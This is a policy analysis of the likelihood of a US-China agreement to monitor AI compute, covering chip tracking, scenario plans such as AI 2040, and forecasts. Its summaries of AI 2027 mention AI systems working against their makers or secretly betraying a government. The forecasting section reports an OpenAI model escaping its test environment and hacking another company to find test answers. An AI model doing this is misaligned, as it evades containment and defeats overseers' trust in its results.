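# How likely is an international agreement to monitor AI compute? Evidence on secret projects, chip tracking and model theft

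## What a compute-monitoring agreement is and what its likelihood means

Training and running an advanced AI system takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and specialised chips in data centres do nearly all of it. The computing power they supply is called compute. A compute-monitoring agreement commits states to declare AI chips or data centres and to let the other parties check the declarations. It may also limit what the parties do with their chips.

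The consent of the United States and China matters most. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

The usual argument for an agreement starts from mistrust between governments. If neither can see how far the other has got with AI, each has reason to assume the worst and hurry. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, suggests that trusted ways of checking claims about AI could ease the pressure towards an arms race. Verification here means the methods one party uses to check that another is keeping to an agreement. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, compares the problem to nuclear arms control, where the information is incomplete and sensitive and the other side may be hiding it on purpose. States fear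 that inspectors will learn their weak points, and companies fear losing the secrecy of the methods that give them their lead.

### Why chips are the thing to watch

The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for basing verification on chips, which are physical objects: advanced AI requires them, large collections of them are hard to hide, suppliers can withhold them, inspectors can measure them, and only a few companies control the supply. A treaty could in principle regulate AI models directly, but the board points out that many properties of a model are hard to verify, even for the people who built it. Data and algorithms are no easier to verify, since anyone can copy and move them undetected.

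That last reason is especially important. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, about half of them Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, whoever designs them. Three companies make most of the fast memory that goes into each chip, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Many more companies, including OpenAI and Amazon, now want chips of their own design, but they are competing for space in the same few factories, according to Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026).

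This argument is incomplete for an agreement with China, because Huawei now builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Ascend chips made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. Inspectors couldn't count them from TSMC's records and would also need access to Chinese factories.

Large AI data centers are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. One AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven running continuously. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. A site that size needs planning permits and conspicuous cooling equipment, and outsiders can find both.

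In *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of enforcement methods, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can reliably detect only sites above about 10 megawatts, assuming nobody is trying to hide the building. They also expect detection to get harder, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute.

### The H100-equivalent

Ten megawatts is enough to power about 10,000 H100-equivalents, the unit in which much of the literature measures compute. AI chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to mean much. A stock of chips is therefore measured by how many Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, would have the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of eight-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs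 about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

H100-equivalents can be used to compare Chinese and American sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The H100-equivalent is still a rough measure because it is based on chips' published specifications, and real performance can differ from those. The electricity needed per H100-equivalent also varies. Horinger's 170 megawatts work out at about two kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, double the figure that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Other things being equal, a site full of Huawei chips should therefore be easier to spot than a site with the same computing power full of Nvidia chips.

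### A ladder of possible agreements

States could agree to much less than inspections, or to a good deal more. The options can be roughly ordered by how much they require a government to reveal or give up.

| Rung | What the parties do | Compute monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident hotline | Officials warn one another when an AI system causes or threatens serious harm | No |
| 2. Notification of large training runs | Developers tell their government or an international body before they train a highly capable model | Only if other states can check |
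| 3. Chip declarations | Each state reports how many AI chips it has and where they are | Only if other states can check |
| 4. Inspected data centres | Inspectors compare the declarations with the chips | Yes |
| 5. Limits on training | The parties cap or ban large training runs, and inspectors look for breaches | Yes |

Some analysts favor less demanding steps for now. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published an argument that a binding US-China agreement with strong enforcement is "probably not possible right now", and that each country should instead advance its own safety measures in parallel with the other's. Such measures might do a lot of good and still leave each government without information about the other's chips.

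Notification goes further. In the version that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer gives notice before training a highly capable model, and its compute supplier confirms the notice before granting access. But because the supplier does the checking, a rival state would have to take the result on trust. A declaration of chips alone has the same defect. Satellites can check part of it without anyone's permission, but the declaring state has not agreed to allow inspections if the images contradict its declaration.

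Compute monitoring in the strict sense therefore begins when the other side gains a right to inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. In its *Summary* of that work, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compares the arrangement to the START nuclear treaties and judges that it could begin almost immediately with current technology.

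All this concerns declared compute, the chips that a state has reported to the other parties. Undeclared compute has to be searched for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) lists ways to do this, including inspecting suspect sites, taking aerial images and checking the records of data-centre suppliers.

The top rung covers very different agreements. The treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would let development continue above a compute threshold, subject to audits and rigorous oversight. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations (single steps of arithmetic) outright. It would also monitor clusters as small as sixteen H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars at the chip's 2022 price. Two other proposals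 in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set the threshold for a ban a thousand times higher, at 10^27 operations.

That factor of a thousand matters a great deal for cheating, because a smaller secret site can break a stricter limit. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second at its peak. A hidden site with 10,000 of them could in principle pass the lower limit in fourteen hours and the higher one in about nineteen months. Real training is slower because chips do not sustain their peak speed, but the ratio between the two times stays the same.

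A cap that nobody may check, however strict, is not compute monitoring at all.

### Covert projects, model theft and distillation

A covert project is an AI development effort that a state hides from the other parties to an agreement. For example, a government might declare every commercial data centre in the country but secretly run another 20,000 chips in a converted factory on a military base.

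Model theft means taking a model's weights, or the secret methods behind them, without permission. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so an intruder who copies them from a rival's data centre can run the model without having paid to train it. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a report that found new American AI data centres open to Chinese spying. Its authors had circulated the report inside the White House.

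Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company can send a rival's chatbot millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, which gives that model some of the rival's ability without access to the weights. According to an account from Fudan University, a White House memorandum accused foreign actors, most of them in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models.

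Inspectors could count every declared chip correctly and still miss all of this.

### Four different likelihoods

At least four different probabilities could answer the question "How likely is a compute-monitoring agreement?", and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

The likelihood of an agreement can refer to four different probabilities. The first is the chance that the parties sign a deal by a given date. This depends heavily on what counts as a deal, since an incident hotline would satisfy a loosely worded question. The second is the chance that the deal includes real monitoring, meaning that each side may check the other's declarations. The third is the chance that the monitoring would catch serious cheating. This means little unless we specify how large a secret project the inspectors must find and how soon, because finding it in year four doesn't help if the project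 needed only two years. The fourth is the chance that the deal lasts, since governments can withdraw, or stay in and quietly stop cooperating.

Take an invented analyst who is thinking about the United States and China up to the end of 2035. She gives a 60 percent chance that they sign some formal agreement on AI. If they do, she sees one chance in four that it lets each side check the other's chips. If it does, she gives 60 percent to the inspectors finding a secret project of 100,000 H100-equivalents within a year of its start. And if all of that holds, she thinks it a coin toss whether the agreement still works ten years after signature. The chance of the whole package is:

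0.60 × 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.045

She can now tell one journalist that a deal is more likely than not (60 percent) and another that a deal with real monitoring is unlikely (15 percent). The chance of a monitored deal that would also catch the cheat is 9 percent, and the chance of one that does so and lasts is 4.5 percent. These answers are consistent, and they would still be if the first journalist had asked about 2030 instead of 2035 and she had said, perhaps, 20 percent. Her reasoning uses 60 percent both for the chance that a deal is signed and for the chance of detection, which assumes that a monitored agreement already exists.

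Multiplying her numbers works only because each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier events have happened. Estimates that different people made for different purposes usually can't be multiplied this way. For instance, a crisis that frightened two governments into signing an agreement might also persuade them to admit inspectors. Monitoring would then be much more likely given a signature than a general survey of their attitudes would suggest.

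Detection also affects how long an agreement lasts, but it is hard to say in which direction. Good detection may help an agreement last by deterring cheating, or it may end the agreement if inspectors find a violation and the injured party withdraws. If inspectors never find anything, an agreement could last for decades while both sides cheat.

Published estimates already distinguish between signing a deal and keeping it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, which its authors recommend but do not present as their best guess about the future. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual authors give the plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Their own analysis puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years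 at roughly 48 percent. If the second figure assumes the deal happens, the two together imply roughly a 2 to 8 percent chance that a deal happens and is still in good order a decade later.

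## Scenarios in which states agree, and scenarios in which they race

The AI Futures Project gives its own plan poor odds, but still wrote 90 pages on how it would go. It calls this exercise "scenario scrutiny" and thinks anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a detailed, plausible story in which the policy succeeds. The group thinks most AI proposals fail this test because the writer gets stuck at some step or discovers side effects that supporters never mentioned. For example, an advocate of a treaty with China would have to specify who counts the chips.

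A plan can pass this test and still be very unlikely. Suppose it needs ten things to go right, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. Each step seems plausible, but the whole plan has only about an 11 percent chance of working. Adding steps lowers the chance further, even though the detail may make the story more convincing. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, made a similar complaint about *AI 2040*. He argued that the format locks in assumptions and makes a story look more coherent than it is, according to *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the scenario (Hamamoto, 2026).

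Dismissing a plan because its story is improbable would also be a mistake. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that every scenario, including the one that eventually happens, contains unlikely events. The 11 percent is the chance of only one route to an agreement. Two governments could also reach a deal two years later, or after a different crisis.

The group graded its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace during 2025. That is decent evidence about its technical forecasts, but almost no evidence about whether it can predict what the Chinese government would sign.

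### Plan A, step by step

*AI 2040* starts from a world in which nobody slows down. According to the AI Futures Project's launch statement, companies in that world build superintelligence (AI that beats the best humans at every kind of thinking) in 2030. In the more detailed timeline in the scenario's appendix, AI takes over programming in early 2030 and superintelligence arrives about a year later.

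Political action starts earlier, in 2027, when Congress passes an AI transparency law that changes little. By 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget. In 2029 the president declares that the race must end and offers China a joint system of regulation, which China accepts.

The two governments first take control of new chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the governments tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to ship only to licensed customers. Both countries send inspectors to the factories.

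The two governments then locate the chips that already exist. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare them first. Within a year the count covers every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 of the roughly 280 million H100-equivalents that exist by then in the scenario. Analysts compare the declarations with suppliers' sales records, and each side inspects the other's sites. By the end of the year each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of AI compute.

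Nobody may start a new training run during that first year. Companies can keep running their existing models (inference) while technicians fit their data centres with devices that confirm no training is happening. Chips move to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. Alexander writes that the full monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Most other countries join by the end of 2029, and the members call themselves the Consortium.

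Training resumes in 2030 under a shared ceiling on how capable AI may become. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same rate, and companies must publish nearly all their research on how they train models. By 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field. The ceiling then stays fixed while researchers, with extensive help from those AIs, work out how to give AI systems the goals people intend them to have. Careful progress toward superintelligence resumes in 2040.

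The plan includes an unusual safeguard in case the deal breaks down. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country's chips are within easy reach of the other's military. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy them rather than lose them. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. Each country would therefore lose much of the compute it had built during the deal. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction. Without it, a decade of building data centres would let a renewed race go much faster than the original one.

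### Which steps the authors predict

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect governments to adopt Plan A, but it presents the effects that would follow as predictions. Alexander gives a more practical version of the rule. The American government makes good choices because the authors say so, but every other country has to behave believably, which includes trying to cheat. Applied to the main steps, the rule gives roughly this:

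| Step | Stipulated or predicted? |
|---|---|
| AI dominates the 2028 US election | Predicted |
| The president offers China a deal and admits Chinese inspectors | Stipulated |
| China accepts | Predicted, given the offer |
| The two sides account for about 99 percent of AI chips | Predicted, given American cooperation |
| Washington keeps to the plan under later presidents | Stipulated |
| The Consortium raises the ceiling at a safe pace | Partly stipulated, since Washington helps to decide |

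The last row is debatable. Mowshowitz reports that many readers, including Richard Ngo, who had helped critique drafts, struggled to tell the aims from the forecasts. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, pointed them to a supplement that separates the two.

The second and third rows matter most for the likelihood of a deal. The chance of agreement in 2029 is the chance that the United States makes such an offer multiplied by the chance that China accepts it. *AI 2040* argues only about how likely China is to accept.

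Chinese leaders in the scenario have the same worries as American ones about unemployment, social unrest, and AI that nobody can control. They are also losing the race, because by 2029 the United States has better models and far more chips. They fear what Washington might do with superintelligence, so an enforced agreement that keeps the two countries level is better for China than a probable defeat.

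The timing of the negotiations in *AI 2040* is a separate weakness. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in July that his median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. If he is right, the negotiators would meet after the process they want to control has begun.

### Plans B, C, D and S

The authors also sketch what happens if the president chooses differently in 2029.

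Plan D is the race scenario, which they consider the most likely. The president promises light regulation so that the US can beat China, and the leading companies go from automated programming to superintelligence in about a year. There is no agreement because the US government never seeks one.

In Plan C, "Burn the Lead", the president does want an agreement and spends a year talking to China, company bosses and other governments. Britain, France, India, Japan and several other middle powers push hard for a deal. The talks fail because China insists on checking American compliance itself and the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The leading American company then pauses briefly on its own, until its competitors catch up.

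In Plan B, the United States merges its main AI companies into one national project, invites other countries to join on American terms, and sabotages China's programme to gain time for safety work. Other governments ask how they can check that the Americans are keeping their own rules, but get no good answer. By 2031 the sabotage has become physical, and the president must choose between trusting the AIs with control and moving closer to war.

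Under Plan S, the US president seeks a worldwide moratorium, China agrees, and governments ban both large training runs and research into better algorithms. By the end of 2030 the moratorium covers 99 percent of the world's AI compute. In a discussion of the launch, one of the authors conceded that Plan S ["might even be better than Plan A"]. They prefer Plan A because they expect a complete halt to collapse within about a decade, with less safety research done in the meantime. Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that trying it might produce evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch to Plan S.

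Some of the group's older work uses different labels. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on its blog, calls Plan B "burn the lead."

Plan C is the most informative of these sketches for estimating the chance of an agreement. The president is worried, allies are supportive and China is willing to talk, but the deal still fails because the Americans won't admit Chinese inspectors. They do admit them in Plan A, but only because the scenario assumes a president who will allow it.

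### Other teams' futures

*AI 2027*, which the same group published in April 2025, has a treaty in both of its endings. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival that stays close partly by stealing one of OpenBrain's models. Late in 2027 OpenBrain's staff find signs that their best system is working against them, and a small committee votes on whether to keep using it.

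In the race ending, the committee decides to continue. Both countries build up AI-run militaries until they are close to war. AI systems then negotiate a peace treaty and use it to put a jointly designed successor in charge, which kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes for caution, the president pools American chips in one project, and the company rebuilds its AI in a form that people can supervise. AI systems again negotiate a treaty, in 2028, but this time the American system is loyal while the Chinese one secretly betrays its own government.

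Governments reach agreement easily in *AI 2027*, but too late to know what they are agreeing to. Superhuman AI triggers the agreement in both endings. A forecasting question about whether the two countries would sign an AI treaty by 2030 would resolve "yes" even in the ending where humanity goes extinct.

*2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes two scenarios, neither of which includes a treaty. In the first, Congress and the White House tighten export controls, stop chip smuggling and curb distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. In the second, Washington leaves the loopholes open and Chinese companies stay within a few months of the leading models.

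Anthropic thinks useful safety talks with China are most likely when America is far ahead, because the lead gives Washington leverage over Beijing. It thinks a close race blocks cooperation because companies skip precautions and governments fear that any safety rule will make them lose first place. The company would profit from the policies it recommends, since they would hold back the Chinese labs it competes with. The talks it describes also fall far short of compute monitoring. Nothing in the paper suggests that a United States with a two-year lead would let Chinese inspectors into its data centres.

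Marsh gives a reason to doubt that a bigger American lead would make a deal more likely. It would make China keener on a deal by worsening China's prospects without one, but it would also make the United States less keen by improving America's. A bigger lead could therefore widen or narrow the range of deals that both would accept, depending on which government is currently reluctant. Anthropic considers only the effect on China.

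In MIRI's 2025 research agenda, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher describe four possible futures. In the one they favour, states build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use it. The others are a US national project that tries to reach superintelligence first, a world with light government regulation in which companies carry on much as they do now, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects.

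These resemble Plans S, B and D, but the off switch adds a way for governments to agree to count chips and install monitoring while they still disagree about whether AI is dangerous. They could decide later whether to halt, which makes the first agreement easier to sign. This doesn't help in the national-project future, where Washington wants to win and would gain little from a switch that also stops its own project. In the light-touch future, no government wants to halt anything. The sabotage standoff needs a good deal of monitoring, because a state can't threaten a project it doesn't know about, but spies would do that monitoring, so no state would have to consent to it.

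### Who keeps the lead, and who inspects whom

Friedman makes the most direct case against Plan A. He argues that the United States and China could both be frightened of AI and still fail to agree on who stays ahead, who sees whose research, who sets the ceiling and who inspects sites with military links. Access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up would attract China, but these terms are the most likely to make Washington reject the deal. Beijing would see terms that protected the American lead as a form of containment that also subjected it to inspections. Better monitoring does not help if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

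According to Hamamoto, the parties in the scenario divide the benefits by giving the United States 35 percent of compute and robots, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent. Based on Epoch AI's figures for the years since 2022, America's share of compute would roughly halve and China's would double. America would still have far more chips than today because the total grows so fast, but governments that see each other as rivals tend to care about shares.

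The authors argue that an American president might accept this because the lead may be worth very little. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that nuclear weapons are much less dangerous to their owners than advanced AI would be. He thinks that under current conditions a country's AIs would more likely than not turn on it, while its missiles are very unlikely to. He adds that superintelligence could let a president or the head of a company take over the country, which gives Americans another reason to want limits.

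I think this answers Friedman in principle, because it explains how a shared danger could settle the question of the lead. A president who expects to win the race and keep control of the result would give up a great deal by signing, while one who expects to lose control of the winning system would give up almost nothing. But this answer depends on what leaders believe, and Friedman objects to that too. He says the authors treat disagreement with them as a lack of information. Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that the Communist Party controls to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect.

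China may also not believe it is losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique by an outside reader, estimates that American models are perhaps eight months ahead and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other areas. A rising power with those strengths might see no need for one of the most invasive agreements in history. One of the scenario's authors replied that this would weaken the argument that China would accept a deal, but would give the United States more reason to want one, since the side that is falling behind usually does.

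The reply is fair, but it shifts the problem from one country to the other. Whichever country is ahead has to be frightened enough to give up its lead, and the scenario accounts for this only when China is behind, by assuming a wise American president. Some of the people Mowshowitz quotes think no acceptable deal exists, because China won't accept less than equality and America won't give up first place. He agrees that finding one would be hard, but answers that deals often look impossible until a crisis makes them worthwhile, as with the lockdowns and cash payments of 2020.

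The pandemic shows that governments will do drastic things to their own citizens in an emergency, but it is weaker evidence that they will open secret sites to a rival. Kokotajlo prefers a closer comparison, the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. After years of hostility, the two countries planned a war together from 1941, with their officials in constant contact. Yet the Americans kept the atomic bomb project secret from the Soviets throughout, and Soviet spies worked to infiltrate it. The alliance shows that rivals can coordinate closely against a common danger, but it lacked the openness about their most important technology that Plan A requires.

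The critic also objects to how the scenario settles disputes. In 2031, American regulators want to ban a Chinese company's method for letting AI learn on the job, and Chinese regulators don't. The president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban on both sides. The critic argues that an agreement is meant to replace this kind of contest with rules, and that no government would put its economy within a rival's reach without knowing how the two would settle a dispute. Experts would argue, possibly for months, about whether an AI project has become dangerous, whereas radar can confirm that missiles are in the air.

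The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to include and left most of it out. He argued that openness about research, together with the threat to destroy compute, would be a big improvement on the present even if governments handled everything else without a clear plan. That may be true once a deal exists, but he didn't address the critic's point that leaders would be less likely to sign a deal with so little structure.

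Friedman's remaining objections concern what each government can do. American data centres are private property, Congress controls spending, courts would hear challenges, and a formal treaty needs Senate approval. China can direct its companies quickly but has little experience with independent audits or with disclosing military sites truthfully. Plan A requires each country to acquire the other's strengths within about three years. It also requires Canadians to accept Chinese data centres that are placed there because Canada is easy to attack.

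The objection casts more doubt on American agreement than on Chinese agreement. Under Plan A, China would get terms that a country in second place might well accept, but nothing in the scenario makes it likely that the United States would offer them.

### Regulating at home first

AI Futures Project has since changed its mind about the order of events. *How to pace the US frontier*, which it published in August 2026, concedes that in reality it may be better to start with American regulation and extend it abroad later. Kokotajlo took the same view in the July interview, arguing that the US should regulate at home and then invite China to match it.

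The post lists four ways to slow American companies, from the simplest to the most demanding:

- a temporary pause on making the best models more capable
- a rule that most compute must go to outside customers (say 70 percent) and to published safety research (say 25 percent)
- a ban on using AI for AI research until it is, for example, nine months old
- a legal limit on risk, which independent assessors would measure

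One worry is that China would overtake the United States. The paper puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need around a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and research, so they would slow down too. If China did get close, Washington could let its companies speed up again.

This order removes the least plausible step in *AI 2040*, in which a president goes almost directly from an election to Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Washington can act at home without anyone else's consent. Beijing might copy the rules because of its own safety worries, and it would be easier to build a treaty from two similar sets of national rules than from nothing. Friedman also wants to start small, though he would begin with narrow obligations between the two countries, limited inspections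 and concessions that either side can reverse. Marsh suggests that a first deal should make each side's AI progress and large data centres visible to the other without limiting what either does.

But domestic rules would gain a year or so at most, by the paper's own estimate, and would use up some of the lead that was supposed to persuade China to negotiate. They also leave the hardest technical work undone. Auditors inside American companies can enforce American law, but a treaty needs monitoring that works even when a foreign government controls the buildings and can tamper with the equipment. If nobody has built the monitoring devices by the time the two governments want a deal, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips until somebody does, according to the paper.

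## Published probability estimates and forecasts

Plan A has six credited authors at the AI Futures Project, and Friedman reports that they put its chance at 3 to 15 percent. They give Plan D, the unrestrained race, 25 to 50 percent, according to a guide for executives by Timewell.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's late July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, gives a slightly higher range. Its summary reports the authors' estimate as a 5 to 20 percent chance of "Plan A (or something like it)". The looser wording could explain much of the difference. A deal that opened data centres to inspectors but let companies keep their research secret would fall short of Plan A, yet it might count as something like it. The authors may also have become more hopeful between the two estimates.

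Kokotajlo raised his probability for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and cut Plan D from 30 to 20 percent, according to Kevin Frazier, who hosts a podcast for the legal-affairs site Lawfare. Frazier cited the figures to him on air on 3 August 2026, and Kokotajlo did not dispute them. Frazier linked the changes to the Hugging Face incident in July, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company to look for the answers to its test. Kokotajlo also called a recent petition "really encouraging". The petition, signed by a thousand employees of AI companies, said that governments should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate on this internationally. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. He didn't say how much the petition had changed his estimate.

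In this revision, Kokotajlo took ten percentage points from Plan D but gave only three to Plan A. He now thought some kind of slowdown more likely, but his estimate of how often a slowdown would take the form of Plan A rose just slightly, from about 21 percent (15 of the 70 points he gave to everything other than Plan D) to 22.5 percent (18 of 80). Some of the other seven points may have gone to Plan S, which also needs China's consent, and some to plans in which America acts alone.

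Plan A includes chip inspections and far more, so these figures are a minimum for the probability of a compute-monitoring agreement. Anyone who gives Plan A an 18 percent chance must give such an agreement at least 18 percent, and more if Plan S or a modest inspection treaty is also possible.

### An early estimate of political alarm

In 2023 an analyst estimated the chance of a "risk awareness moment", which probably has to come before any international agreement to monitor AI compute. After this point, enough policymakers fear extreme harm from AI that drastic measures become possible, though not certain. The analyst gave a 44 percent chance that policy elites in the United States had already passed this point, and a 54 percent chance that those in China had. Under a different scenario, the analyst put the chance of such a moment by 2026 at 60 percent.

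A deal needs both countries. If the two outcomes were independent, the chance that both elites had passed the point would have been 0.44 × 0.54, or about 24 percent. Fear in one country probably spreads to the other, which would raise the joint chance, but to no more than the American 44 percent.

These numbers rested on one person's judgement of what policy elites believed, and they left out the general public. The American figure now looks too high. By mid-2025 a new US administration had published an action plan that emphasised American dominance in AI, though it kept a place for diplomacy about catastrophic risks, according to the background notes to Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026), a question on a betting site. American officials may have been alarmed in 2023 and their successors not. If so, it was a mistake to treat alarm as a point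 that a country passes once, because an election can reverse it.

The 60 percent estimate for 2026 is harder to score, because that year's main evidence shows some concern but hardly a drastic measure. The American and Chinese leaders met in Beijing that May and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

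The analyst also saw at least a 40 percent chance that there would be enough time to conclude an agreement on AI training runs before it stopped being useful. This is not an estimate of the chance of an agreement, because states could have enough time and still not sign.

### Crowd forecasts

Metaculus is a website that combines many volunteers' probability estimates into one forecast. In June 2026, the combined forecast of 144 volunteers was a 9 percent chance that the US and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. That is a fairly large number of forecasters for this subject, but the forecast predates the Hugging Face incident.

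The probability of compute monitoring could be higher or lower than 9 percent. The figure excludes a deal in which the two governments count each other's chips without limiting anything, but it could include a deal that limits AI on paper without allowing anyone to check compliance.

Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development, so a treaty that only monitors it would count. In August 2025 the forecasts were 17 percent by 2030, 25 percent by 2035 and 42 percent by 2040. A near-identical question, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, requires only that both countries sign. Signing should be at least as likely as becoming a party by any given date, because a government can sign a treaty years before it becomes a party, and in the United States the Senate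 has to consent in between.

In October 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* page showed a 26 percent chance of signing a treaty by 2030 and a 16 percent chance of being party to one by then. Taken literally, these forecasts imply about a 40 percent chance that signing by 2030 would not lead to being party to a treaty by the same deadline.

But only 26 people had forecast signing and only 22 had forecast joining, so the gap may have nothing to do with the Senate. In January 2025, when the signing question had 19 forecasters, Metaculus showed a 71 percent chance of a signature by 2040. By October it was 50 percent. It seems likelier that the chance fell because a few people started or stopped forecasting than because the government changed in Washington. The change of government should also have lowered the chance of joining by 2040, but that rose from 37 percent in October 2024, according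 to an earlier copy of the Metaculus page, to 42 percent in August 2025.

Forecasters give higher probabilities to events that require less from China. In July 2026, 86 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a new international organization focused on AI safety before 2029 at 35 percent. The question requires at least three G7 countries to take part, but not China. Even so, the factors listed as lowering the chance include American opposition to AI safety agreements and to international oversight.

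In June 2026, 106 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of US restrictions on compute capacity before 2050 at 39.9 percent. The other group of forecasters gave a slightly higher chance, 42 percent, to a US-China treaty with a deadline ten years earlier, even though a treaty needs a foreign government's agreement and US restrictions don't. This is some reason to doubt the 42 percent, though both estimates could be right, since a treaty might monitor AI without restricting compute.

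### Betting markets

In a prediction market, people buy shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays one dollar costs 20 cents, the market's estimate is 20 percent. Anyone who thinks the true chance is 40 percent can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. This works when enough money is at stake to make correcting the price worth somebody's time.

Manifold, where people bet with play money, has the closest match to compute monitoring on any of these sites. Its *Which AI Hardware Governance Scenarios Will Come True?* includes a US-China treaty that uses hardware-enabled mechanisms by 2030. These are features of AI chips that can help outsiders check how somebody is using the chips. In May 2026 the price implied a 34 percent chance. Even a non-binding treaty would count, as would an agreement only to develop the mechanisms or adopt them later.

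Only three people had traded in that market. Two of its five scenarios stood at exactly 50 percent and two more, including the treaty, at 34 percent. These figures look more like the result of a few small bets than of five separate judgements.

Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* has much stricter rules. The moratorium must cover the most advanced AI systems and have real enforcement, such as compute monitoring, inspections or penalties. By March 2026, nine traders had put the chance of one by the end of 2033 at 23 percent. But this market doesn't require China's consent either, since it would also count a moratorium adopted by an American-led coalition that credibly threatened everyone else, which is closer to Plan B than to Plan A.

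Prices in markets this small can move a lot for no obvious reason. On 7 March 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 9 percent chance that the two governments would sign an agreement before 2027 restricting frontier AI research to reduce the risk of extinction. Three days later the price was 6 percent. The question about a shared US-China safety benchmark by the end of 2027 stood at 25 percent in May, though nobody had traded in it. An automated forecast on the same Manifold page puts the chance at 7 percent.

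Prediction market prices are weak evidence when little money has been bet. On 13 May 2026, traders on Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, were paying about 62 cents for a share that would pay $1 if the Trump administration announced an AI safety channel with China by 22 May. Seven people had traded a total of $72, according to the market tracker Struct. Orrery's *Will Trump announce AI export restrictions relief for China?* shows that by 18 May total trading had reached $7,300 and the price was 9 cents.

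The two leaders agreed to start a dialogue on AI that same month. Traders could have expected this and still sold shares at a low price, because the market required a definitive announcement from the American side within days, and expressions of openness did not count.

Panels of selected experts would avoid some of these problems, but the panels so far have mostly covered related subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth round of a regular survey, which covered AI research, company valuations, hiring and infrastructure. For the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), professional forecasters from Metaculus judged how likely various confidence-building measures between the United States and China were to succeed. Those measures would reduce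 the danger from AI in nuclear command systems, and a government could accept all of them without revealing any data centres.

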